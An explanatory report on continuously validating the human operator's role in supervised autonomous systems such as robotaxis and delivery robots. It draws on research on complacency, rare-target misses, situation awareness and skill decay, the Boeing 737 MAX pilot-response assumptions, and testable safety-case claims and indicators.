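# Continuous validation of the human-machine team in supervised autonomy

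## How the operator's job changes as machines do more

In supervised autonomy, a machine carries out a task and a person, the operator, oversees it or helps when needed. Driverless taxis, pavement delivery robots, uncrewed survey ships and inspection drones all work this way. The operator may be on board or hundreds of kilometres away. Engineers often call the operator and machine a human-machine team, which Neogi, Graydon and colleagues define in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* as people and machine agents working interdependently towards a collective goal.

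Validation means showing that the whole system, including the people, performs as needed in real use. Developers do most of it before release. Continuous validation extends it for as long as the system is in service, largely because the operator's job keeps changing as the machine takes over more of the task.

### From driving to answering questions

A van driver delivering groceries sees the road directly, hears the engine and feels the brakes. The driver makes every decision, from choosing the route to judging whether a child at the kerb is about to step out, and is responsible for all of them. The work is tiring, but it gives constant practice and quick feedback. For example, a driver who drifts out of lane usually knows at once.

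Suppose the van now steers and brakes by itself while the same person stays in the seat. The driver has the same view of the road but only one decision left, which is whether to take over, and has to make it at every moment of the shift. The driver is still as responsible for the result as before. Neogi and colleagues call this an authority–responsibility mismatch, where one agent has the authority to act and another answers for the result. Because the driver answers for what the van does, the driver has to monitor it, which is a task the driver never had before.

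In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah describe two ways an operator can regain control. Either the operator notices that the machine is doing something inappropriate and takes over unprompted, or the machine reaches its limits and hands the problem to the operator. In the second case, the operator must quickly understand a situation that the machine could not interpret.

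Next the person moves from the van to a desk. At first a remote operator may watch live video from two or three vehicles. Later nobody watches any vehicle continuously. Instead, in what is called exception management, a vehicle sends the operator a question and some camera views only when it cannot settle something alone. The operator answers the question and is responsible for that answer, while the machine handles everything between requests.

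A delivery fleet in Seoul went through the last of these changes in under two years. Woowa Brothers, which runs the food delivery platform Baemin, started with four robots in February 2025 and now has more than 20 (Lee, 2026, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*). Operators used to watch every robot continuously. The monitoring system now gives them specific tasks only when a robot needs help, and one operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three.

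According to the company's figures, remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of the initial level, while the number of robots per operator has risen roughly seven- to tenfold. If each robot makes about as many deliveries an hour as before, an operator with a full set of robots handles about as many interventions an hour as at the start. However, an operator who opens a request about a blocked crossing no longer knows how the robot got there, as one who had watched it approach did. Despite the headline, the 99.2% is a share of distance travelled, not of journeys. It is a poor guide to workload because a robot standing still while it waits for an answer takes up the operator's time without adding to the distance.

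### Three arrangements, and what happens when the person does not act

A vehicle labeled "autonomous" may still have people watching it. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes field staff quietly following delivery robots that appeared to be navigating the streets unassisted. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which questioned seven US autonomous vehicle companies in 2026, reported that such companies still rely on remote workers in difficult driving situations. Most of this human involvement takes one of three forms.

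| Arrangement | What the operator watches | When the operator acts | If the operator does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | One machine, constantly | On noticing a problem, or at an alert | The machine's error runs its course, often within seconds |
| Remote monitor | Several machines, through video and status displays | On noticing a problem, or at an alert | A machine that has not detected its own problem carries on |
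| Remote assistant | Nothing until a request arrives | Only when asked | The machine stays in its fallback, often at a standstill |

The fallback is what the machine does to stay safe when it gets no usable human response. A safety driver often has to make up for a missing fallback, and cannot always do so. In an unfinished study of 48 road crashes, Sherry and Bashatah looked at ten rear-end collisions with usable data, which involved ordinary motorists in cars with some automation, not professional safety drivers. In three, harder braking was needed to prevent the crash. In the other seven, avoiding the crash would have taken a deceleration of more than 0.7 g. They class intervention in those seven as impossible, so even an attentive driver could not be expected to prevent similar crashes.

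A remote monitor's lapses are harder to see. Neogi and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania State University group's simulation of a drone delivery service that used five electric aircraft for 60 flights in a day. One battery had degraded so much that an aircraft took off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers varied which team members had which information and when the checks took place. No form of monitoring detected the fault perfectly. The agents were computer models that could not get bored or tired, so the timing of checks and the spread of information were enough to cause the misses.

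Remote assistance is advice or information given to a machine from a distance while the machine keeps control. In remote driving, by contrast, a person outside the vehicle directly controls its movement. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistance for the company's driverless taxis. The assistants do not monitor vehicles continuously, and the vehicle can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 vehicles.

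If an assistant is slow to answer, the vehicle usually waits, which is safe for its passengers but can endanger other people. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the spike in requests created a backlog, and late answers added to congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports in its account of a later hearing that at least three vehicles hindered emergency services, one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to two fires found their route blocked.

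If the operator of an uncrewed ship does not respond, the ship may wait or go ahead, depending on its level of control. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, describes five such levels defined by a European defence group. At the second, "directed", the ship may suggest an action but does not carry it out until the operator permits it. At the third, "delegated", the ship announces an action and carries it out unless the operator objects within a certain time, so an operator who has left the desk approves it by default. One ship may run different functions at different levels, so the operator has to know which rule applies to each. Haagensen (2026), an executive at the survey company Ocean Infinity, in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, describes several uncrewed vessels working under one onshore control centre, whose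 staff monitor them and intervene when required.

*Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) describes a project that took teams of inspection drones from the laboratory into Boulby Mine in England and drew up an operating concept meant to guarantee early intervention where required. Operators in the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants have supervised automatic controls for decades, reading displays and responding to alarms while the controls hold the process steady.

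### What approval rests on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. For the delivery van, the top claim might be that the van is acceptably safe on certain streets below a certain speed. Narrower claims support it. One could be that when the van cannot interpret a scene, it stops, and an operator gives a correct answer before the stop becomes a hazard. Brake tests can support the part about stopping, but the part about the operator needs evidence about people. That part holds only while enough operators are on duty, the video shows them what they need, and they are not busy with another van.

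Engineers have been slower to examine that half. Preston and colleagues at the University of York reviewed 22 projects on assuring autonomous and AI systems that a York-based programme had supported. Only one, on an AI tool for the Welsh ambulance service, had applied a method for understanding the wider work system around the technology. Aviation has studied human factors for longer, but Neogi and colleagues report that it still lacks a well-established industry document on how to validate the human-machine interactions assumed in an aircraft's safety assessment.

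The great advantage of validation before release is control. A test team can insert a fault at a chosen moment and repeat it with 30 operators in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. The weakness is that operators know they are being tested. Sherry and Bashatah point out that a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, whereas a pilot on a routine passenger flight expects none. They trace the three-second reaction time still found in US flight-test guidance to a circular of July 1968. Crews then watched their autopilots constantly, which justified the figure, but they no longer do.

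Validation in service uses records of actual operators handling actual requests, including on night shifts. These records show whether the team is doing the job now, while testing before release shows whether it can do the job under known conditions. However, nobody can stage a real emergency on a public road, and dangerous events are ideally too rare to count. Neogi and colleagues also warn that, with a new form of human-machine team, some gaps in the designers' knowledge may come to light only after long use. A later failure therefore does not always mean that the testing was careless.

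### Why the human part does not stay as approved

A software update can change the operator's job. Waymo set its rules for when cars ask an assistant to confirm a dark traffic signal during early deployment, out of caution, and found them effective in smaller outages. After the San Francisco power cut, it began a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about outages so that they proceed more decisively. Assistants should then receive fewer requests, but the dark signals they still see will probably be the unusual ones, and they will probably have had less practice with ordinary ones. Response times measured before the update may therefore not apply after it.

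Growth has a similar effect. Companies assign more machines to each person because the machines have improved, and on an average day the improvement may well offset the extra work. But a citywide power cut can leave many vehicles needing help at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. If he is right, testing only the cars' driving software would probably not have exposed the problem.

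Staff turnover changes the team even when the machine stays the same. Operators who worked through the early trials saw the machine fail often and learned what its failures look like. Their replacements may pass the same course without ever having seen it fail. Evidence from the first group does not necessarily apply to the second, and a company that has replaced most of its operators since approval is relying on people who were not in the original trials. Haagensen notes that working patterns also change when survey work moves ashore, including shifts, handovers and collaboration.

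Neogi and colleagues observe that delaying a task has immediate consequences, but a missed check usually goes unnoticed when everything is going well. An operator who has skipped checks for six trouble-free months has therefore had the same feedback as one who made them all, with less effort. People who seldom intervene may also become less ready to do so.

### Why separate tests do not add up

Suppose, for illustration only, that a machine misreads one difficult scene in a hundred, and that an operator tested alone also misjudges one in a hundred. It is tempting to multiply the two and expect one joint failure in ten thousand. The correct expression is

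P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(operator fails, given that the machine has failed).

A test of the operator alone does not measure the last term. If operators miss 30 of every 100 scenes that the machine has already misread, the joint rate is 3 in 1,000, thirty times the hoped-for figure. There is good reason to expect some link between the machine's errors and the operator's. A remote operator sees the world through the machine's sensors, and Lynch points out that faulty sensors may give the operator inaccurate information. *Attune* (2026), a paper on a tool for studying robot operators' attention, cites evidence that the way a robot presents its autonomy also affects a remote operator's awareness of the situation.

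The formula also treats the person purely as a backup, but a remote assistant can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes such a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still extended. Nobody was hurt, and investigators have not determined the cause. A month before the incident, Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles after reports of its cars passing school buses. In this case, though, the car had stopped correctly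 and sent a sensible prompt, so a test that ended there would have recorded a success and missed the assistant's error.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose looking for failures at the points where information passes from machine to person or back. Their worked example is an invented air traffic control room in which an AI system recommends landing sequences. The recommendation may change too often, or take the controller too long to understand. If this keeps happening, the controller may ignore the system altogether or accept its advice without understanding it. Separate tests of the software's accuracy and the controller's skill may not reveal either outcome.

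Tests built around single prompts miss other work as well. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries, a remote assistant called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. During the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. An assistant could answer every request correctly and still leave the street blocked. To find such problems in advance, a company has to run tests that combine vehicles, operators and the software that assigns requests, with many vehicles in trouble at once.

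## Why people who seldom intervene may be less ready to do so

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. She was writing about industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits. She reasoned that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

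Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does. However, an operator who has only been watching has had little practice. Bainbridge describes how experienced plant operators move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while novices overshoot and correct back and forth. A former expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a novice, and may not be able to tell whether an odd response from the plant is due to a fault or to their own clumsy control.

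A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is working. That person cannot verify the controller's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Having the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

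Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's studies and industrial experience, and it mainly concerns people who must take control. A remote assistant who answers requests all day is not idle, and she accepts that frequent alarms give an operator plenty of practice. When judging whether her warning applies to a particular job, it helps to separate four possible problems, because they need different remedies. A rest break, for example, may restore attention but will not bring back a forgotten skill.

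| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example from supervising delivery vans |
|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | The operator stops looking closely at a machine that seldom fails | A monitor misses a van creeping into a cycle lane |
| Rare targets | The operator looks, but misses something that hardly ever appears | An assistant takes a school bus for yet another parked coach |
| Out-of-date picture | The operator does not know what has happened so far | An operator takes control without knowing that a cyclist is behind the van |
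| Skill decay | The operator can no longer do the task well | A former driver misjudges a tight turn after months at a desk |

### Attention that fades during monitoring

Citing experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this monitoring, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm fails.

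*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people notice the failures of an automatic routine. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while the routine watched for system malfunctions. The share of malfunctions it caught either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

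Because the researchers set the reliability themselves, the experiment is good evidence that the pattern of reliability affected detection. But it compared constant with changing automation, and the constant group included people with a consistently poor routine. The result therefore suggests that people check less when a machine's performance never varies, though it does not establish that they check better machines less.

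The researchers also had people do the monitoring with no other task. Detection was then very efficient, and the routine's reliability made no difference. When they had other tasks, then, participants had probably shifted their attention to the steering and the fuel, which needed it all the time, rather than simply tired of watching. Sessions of 30 minutes cannot show what happens over an eight-hour shift, when boredom may well matter more.

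The word "complacency" in the paper's title suggests a fault of character, which may mislead managers. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing a machine needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. They give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Even a conscientious overseer may lack the necessary control over their attention, and telling them to concentrate harder is unlikely to help for long.

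Evidence from driving is less consistent. The meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier studies of cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises. Some found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

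### Targets missed because they are rare

An alert operator can look straight at the right image and still miss what matters because it so seldom appears. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied this in breast screening at an urban hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases as a single set, so that half the cases they saw contained cancer.

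The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in the special session. The images were the same, so harder cases cannot explain the difference. Rarity may not be the only cause, though, because people reading images in a special session may try harder and do not have a clinic's other demands on their time.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* illustrates how large the effect can be, using data from a computer game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them in 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Unlike with the mammograms, the rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap could come from rare items being harder to recognise.

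One of the researchers, Stephen Mitroff, pointed out that about one mammogram in 100 or 200 contains a cancer, but any particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer. Similarly, a remote assistant may answer 200 requests in a shift and still meet a particular hazard only once a year. Assistants who handle many requests may therefore still have little practice with the dangerous ones.

Rare misses also barely affect an overall accuracy score. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 500 shows a loading school bus with its lights flashing. An assistant who misses 30% of these and answers every other prompt correctly is still 99.94% accurate.

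Some of these errors may be hasty answers rather than failures to see. In a laboratory search task, people who could correct their last response caught their mistakes, apparently because they had known the target was there but had answered too fast. A remote assistant might likewise benefit from a moment to withdraw an answer, but only if the vehicle waited that long before moving.

### An out-of-date picture of the situation

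Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge describes how operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. By the time they took control, they had made predictions and decisions about the plant that a list of current readings could not have given them. An operator who has to act at once has had no time to develop this understanding.

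A NASA simulator experiment published in 2014 shows how experienced people can lose track of their situation. The 16 pilots flew the Boeing 747-400 for airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. On some flights the researchers took away the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from one point on the route to the next, so the pilots had to navigate with older radio beacons.

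Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But later in the flight, four pilots failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven put the point at which they had to abandon the landing in the wrong place, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot avoided all such errors. The researchers traced the more serious errors to pilots not checking where they were and what had to happen next, which the computer normally does for them.

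In another part of the experiment, the researchers secretly disabled the warning system and made the pilot's own altimeter read wrongly. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared the reading with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. All 16 would have received full marks on a test that recorded only whether they noticed the problem.

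Every two minutes or so, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time when the navigation computer was working and 5% when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, accounting for roughly 30% of the variation between pilots). The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had always navigated by hand, and it measured everyone at a single point in their careers, so it does not establish that automation let their minds wander and that this weakened their navigation skills. The less careful pilots may have both daydreamed more and navigated worse from the start.

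Regaining awareness of the situation takes time. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on human oversight, cites evidence that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take over. At 30 kilometres an hour, a van covers 225 metres in that time. A person in the vehicle can at least look out of the window, while a remote operator has to piece the scene together from camera views.

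### Skills that decay without use

The same 16 pilots also flew by hand, and their skills were largely intact, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot and other flying aids switched off. Switching off the aids made no statistically significant difference to course, speed or altitude errors during arrival and approach, but with so few pilots only a large difference would have shown up. However, speed control was worse without the aids during the hectic climb after an abandoned landing.

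These pilots seem to have retained their well-learned physical skills better than the habit of keeping track of the flight. Refresher training for remote drivers might therefore spend as much time on working out what a vehicle is doing as on steering it. However, all 16 pilots had learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation, whereas an operator who has never driven a delivery van has no old skill to fall back on. Bainbridge was already worried in 1983 that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator.

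During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software before and after they began using it. In the three months before, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they used the software on some days and not on others, and found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

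This result is worrying, but the study's design cannot show that the software caused it. All four centres introduced the software within about three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. For example, the number of examinations, including those with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, so they could not check whether the examinations had become more hurried. The decline remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

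Another reason for caution is that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software on, still below the 28.4% they had managed before they began using it. Something may have lowered detection in every examination, such as busier doctors or patients with fewer adenomas, although the difference could be due to chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, likewise warned against concluding that AI alone was the cause.

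Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The doctors had been practising for 27.6 years on average, and Budzyń and colleagues thought such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over a short period for other reasons. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI support may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That sounds more like reduced attention than lost skill, and extra practice might do little to fix it.

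A longer study found that doctors' unassisted detection did not fall after the software came into use. An October 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes the study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations improved, and the others did not change. The research team included developers of the software, and this study was observational too, but its results make it hard to claim that working with AI inevitably erodes a doctor's skill. A company that wants to know about its own operators would do well to measure their skill before a change and for much longer than three months afterwards.

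### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, combined several of these ideas in a 2017 paper. As Saghafian and colleagues explain it, her "automation conundrum" is that improving a machine can make its operator less able to intervene when necessary. As the machine becomes more reliable, the operator has less reason to look at information about it, so their understanding of the situation goes out of date. When they do need to intervene, they are less likely to notice in time or to choose the right response.

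A system can become safer even as its operator becomes less effective, if the machine improves enough. Suppose, again for illustration, that a machine makes a dangerous error on one trip in 1,000 and its operator misses 10% of these errors. One trip in 10,000 then ends with an uncorrected error. If the machine improves to one error in 10,000 trips, but the operator becomes less attentive and misses half of them, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to one in 20,000 trips. The system is now twice as safe, but a company that assumed the operator had not changed would expect it to be ten times as safe.

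The conundrum is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The researchers considered the degree higher if the machine took over more stages of a task or did more within a stage. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and calculated how this ranking correlated with performance. The correlation could range from −1 to +1, where +1 means that performance always improved with more automation.

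Higher degrees of automation were associated with better performance while the automation worked (average correlation +0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). They were also associated with lower situation awareness (−0.29). Harm was most likely where the machine went from helping people analyse information to choosing what to do. A driverless van is well past that point because it chooses almost all of its own actions.

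These averages show how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much. Not all of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and some of those that did found no decline. The meta-analysis also compared machines by how much of the task they did, but Endsley's argument is largely about how reliable they are, so the meta-analysis supports it only indirectly.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in complex work settings, doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. In 2020 they reported results from experienced operators that went against the predicted trade-off. Like the sociologist Charles Perrow, they believe that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, so findings from simple ones do not automatically apply to complex ones. They think researchers should study complex systems directly and draw general principles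 from those studies.

The two sides disagree partly about which experiments resemble a remote assistant's job. A control-room crew has colleagues, procedures and years of training, which may protect it when the automation fails. A remote assistant working alone through a queue of short, similar questions is arguably closer to a laboratory participant. Neither side's evidence comes from remote assistants, so an operating company cannot use it to settle the question for its own staff.

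### Active jobs and vehicles that can wait

Safety drivers may not think this research describes them. In CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026), operators in Singapore reject the idea that they "sit there and do nothing". Their responsibilities include learning to drive a left-hand-drive vehicle and giving feedback on the vehicle's performance. Having to give feedback gives drivers a reason to keep watching the vehicle that they would lack if they were only waiting for an emergency.

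Being busy does not by itself keep people ready to intervene. Participants in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues missed more failures because they had other things to do. A second task probably helps if it directs attention to the road and the vehicle, and does harm if it draws attention to a form or a tablet. Experience may also matter. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on remote ship monitoring in which skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies with several alarms at once. Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed, and point to cases in which operators caught a machine's errors.

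Companies such as Waymo, whose cars can reject an assistant's advice, can also answer that their vehicles do not depend on a quick human response. Bainbridge would have partly agreed with this approach. She wrote that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to do it automatically. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was essential. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

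A good fallback makes several of these mechanisms less dangerous. If a van can stop safely and wait, an assistant has time to study the scene, and nobody has to watch a screen for hours in case something happens. But the van has to detect its own mistake before it can stop, and a late or wrong answer from the assistant can still endanger people, as in the San Francisco power cut and the Austin school bus case.

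## Stating what the safety case assumes about the operator

A safety case for a driverless van might include the sentence "If the van cannot cope, the operator will intervene." Nothing that happens in service could prove this wrong. If an operator takes four minutes to respond, the company can say that the operator did intervene. If nobody responds during a power cut, the company can say that it never meant to cover power cuts.

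To be testable, the claim has to name the event that requires a response, the response, the time budget, the conditions in which the claim applies, the measurement and the threshold. The time budget is how long after the machine requests help the operator can respond before it is too late. A testable version might be that when a van stops and requests help, an operator opens the request within 60 seconds, on any shift, with up to 120 vans on the road. The company checks this from the times in its logs, and the claim fails if operators open fewer than 95% of a month's requests within 60 seconds.

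Writing the claim this way also makes people ask where the numbers came from. The 60 seconds should be based on how long a van can stand in the road before it endangers somebody. If the company chose the figure because its operators usually take about 50 seconds, the claim describes how quickly the current staff respond and has little to do with safety.

### An untested assumption in the Boeing 737 MAX

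The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing had to assess the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and follow a memorised procedure, all without exceptional skill or strength. It classified the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

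Boeing used a simulator to check how pilots would respond, but it made the stabiliser move without simulating the fault behind the movement. In service, a faulty sensor would also make the control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. An airline crew would therefore have to interpret several problems at once and work out which procedure came first, while the pilots in the simulator had only one problem to interpret.

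On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar fault, killing 157. The NTSB found that the crews responded differently from one another and not as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing had assumed that a pilot could respond in about four seconds, but CBS News reports that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the condition "catastrophic". That result was a good reason to test more pilots, although one pilot's result cannot establish a typical response time.

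Another sign came in ordinary service the day before the Lion Air crash, when MCAS misfired on the same aircraft. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain logged some of the alerts but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know about them. The log also omitted that two trained pilots had needed help from a third, which was evidence against Boeing's assumption.

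Even after the first crash, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, relied on an optimistic assumption about how pilots would respond. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More MAX Crashes* (2019) reports that the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said at a hearing that the FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow its new instructions and react within 10 seconds. The time limit and threshold make this assumption look testable, but they are not evidence that crews would meet it. The FAA had told pilots to use the procedure for another fault, but Mica Endsley, whose work on situation awareness led to the "automation conundrum", told the committee that the signs of an MCAS fault were significantly different.

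The assumption about pilots was one of several causes of the crashes. MCAS also acted on a single sensor, and Boeing had removed mention of MCAS from the crews' manual. The assumption helped justify the "major" classification, which determined how demanding the requirements were for the rest of the design.

Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, a manufacturer seeking approval for a new airliner must show that it has used realistic pilot response times, based on test data, analysis or other technical validation. The rule takes effect only once the FAA has issued certain regulations. The FAA also aimed to have revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. The law applies when a manufacturer seeks approval, so it would not reveal a response time that became unrealistic years later.

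### Four claims for an invented fleet

A hypothetical company, whose figures are all invented, runs 120 driverless delivery vehicles from one control room. Its operators answer prompts from the vehicles and occasionally drive one remotely. A prompt is safety-critical if a wrong answer could put someone in danger. The company's safety case makes four claims about what happens when a vehicle needs help.

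| Claim (invented) | Event | Required response and time budget | Conditions | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A vehicle sends a request | An operator picks it up within 60 seconds | All shifts, up to 120 vehicles in service | Times in the request log | 95% of requests |
| B | A vehicle sends a safety-critical prompt | An operator answers correctly before the vehicle acts | All shifts, at the usual workload | Later review of recordings, and planted tests | At least 95% of prompts |
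| C | An operator takes a call that needs remote driving | The handover is complete within 20 seconds | Approved routes, with a working video link | Times in the control log | At least 99% of handovers |
| D | Nobody answers a request | The vehicle reaches a safe stop by itself, within the stretch of road it can tell is clear | All routes, with or without a network connection | Vehicle logs and track tests | Every time |

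Claim A limits only the time until an operator opens the request, and Claim B covers only whether the answer is right. An operator who opens a request in five seconds and answers it correctly four minutes later violates neither claim, so the company should also set a time limit for the answer.

A monthly percentage can also hide a few hours in which operators respond late to many requests. Suppose the invented fleet sends 10,000 requests in a month, 400 of them during a power cut. If operators pick up all 400 late and everything else on time, they still meet the limit for 96% of requests, and Claim A passes. The same could happen with a rare type of request, such as calls for remote driving. The company can guard against this by also applying the threshold to each hour and each type of request, although results from small groups are less certain.

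Claim B allows ten wrong answers in every 200 safety-critical prompts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the vehicle does with a wrong answer. If it checks each answer against its own sensors and does not move when they conflict, 95% accuracy might be enough. That figure looks much too low if the vehicle follows answers without checking them and each wrong one could send it past a loading school bus. The company would have to justify the figure in its safety case.

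### Indicators that can prove a claim wrong

The road vehicle industry calls a measurement that works this way a safety performance indicator. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products, requires these indicators. Philip Koopman, the self-driving safety expert who commented on the San Francisco power cut, and his colleague Aaron Kane define the term more strictly in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). They define an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false.

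Much of what companies measure does not count as an indicator under this definition. Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. Similarly, the average pickup time of 22 seconds in the invented control room becomes an indicator only when the company sets a limit and names the claim that fails if operators exceed it.

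One bad event does not always breach a threshold. Koopman and Kane describe a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. After such an incident, the company has to check the whole fleet's record to judge whether this was the one it had allowed for or part of a trend. For claims A, B and C, the company similarly needs enough cases to tell a real decline from bad luck. Claim D allows no failures, so a single vehicle that keeps moving when it should have stopped disproves it.

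An indicator that stays within its threshold is much weaker evidence. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that a claim can be false while its indicator still passes. The invented company measures pickup times, but it mainly wants vehicles to get help in time. If operators learn to open each request at once and then leave it while they finish another, pickup times will look excellent even though vehicles are still waiting for help.

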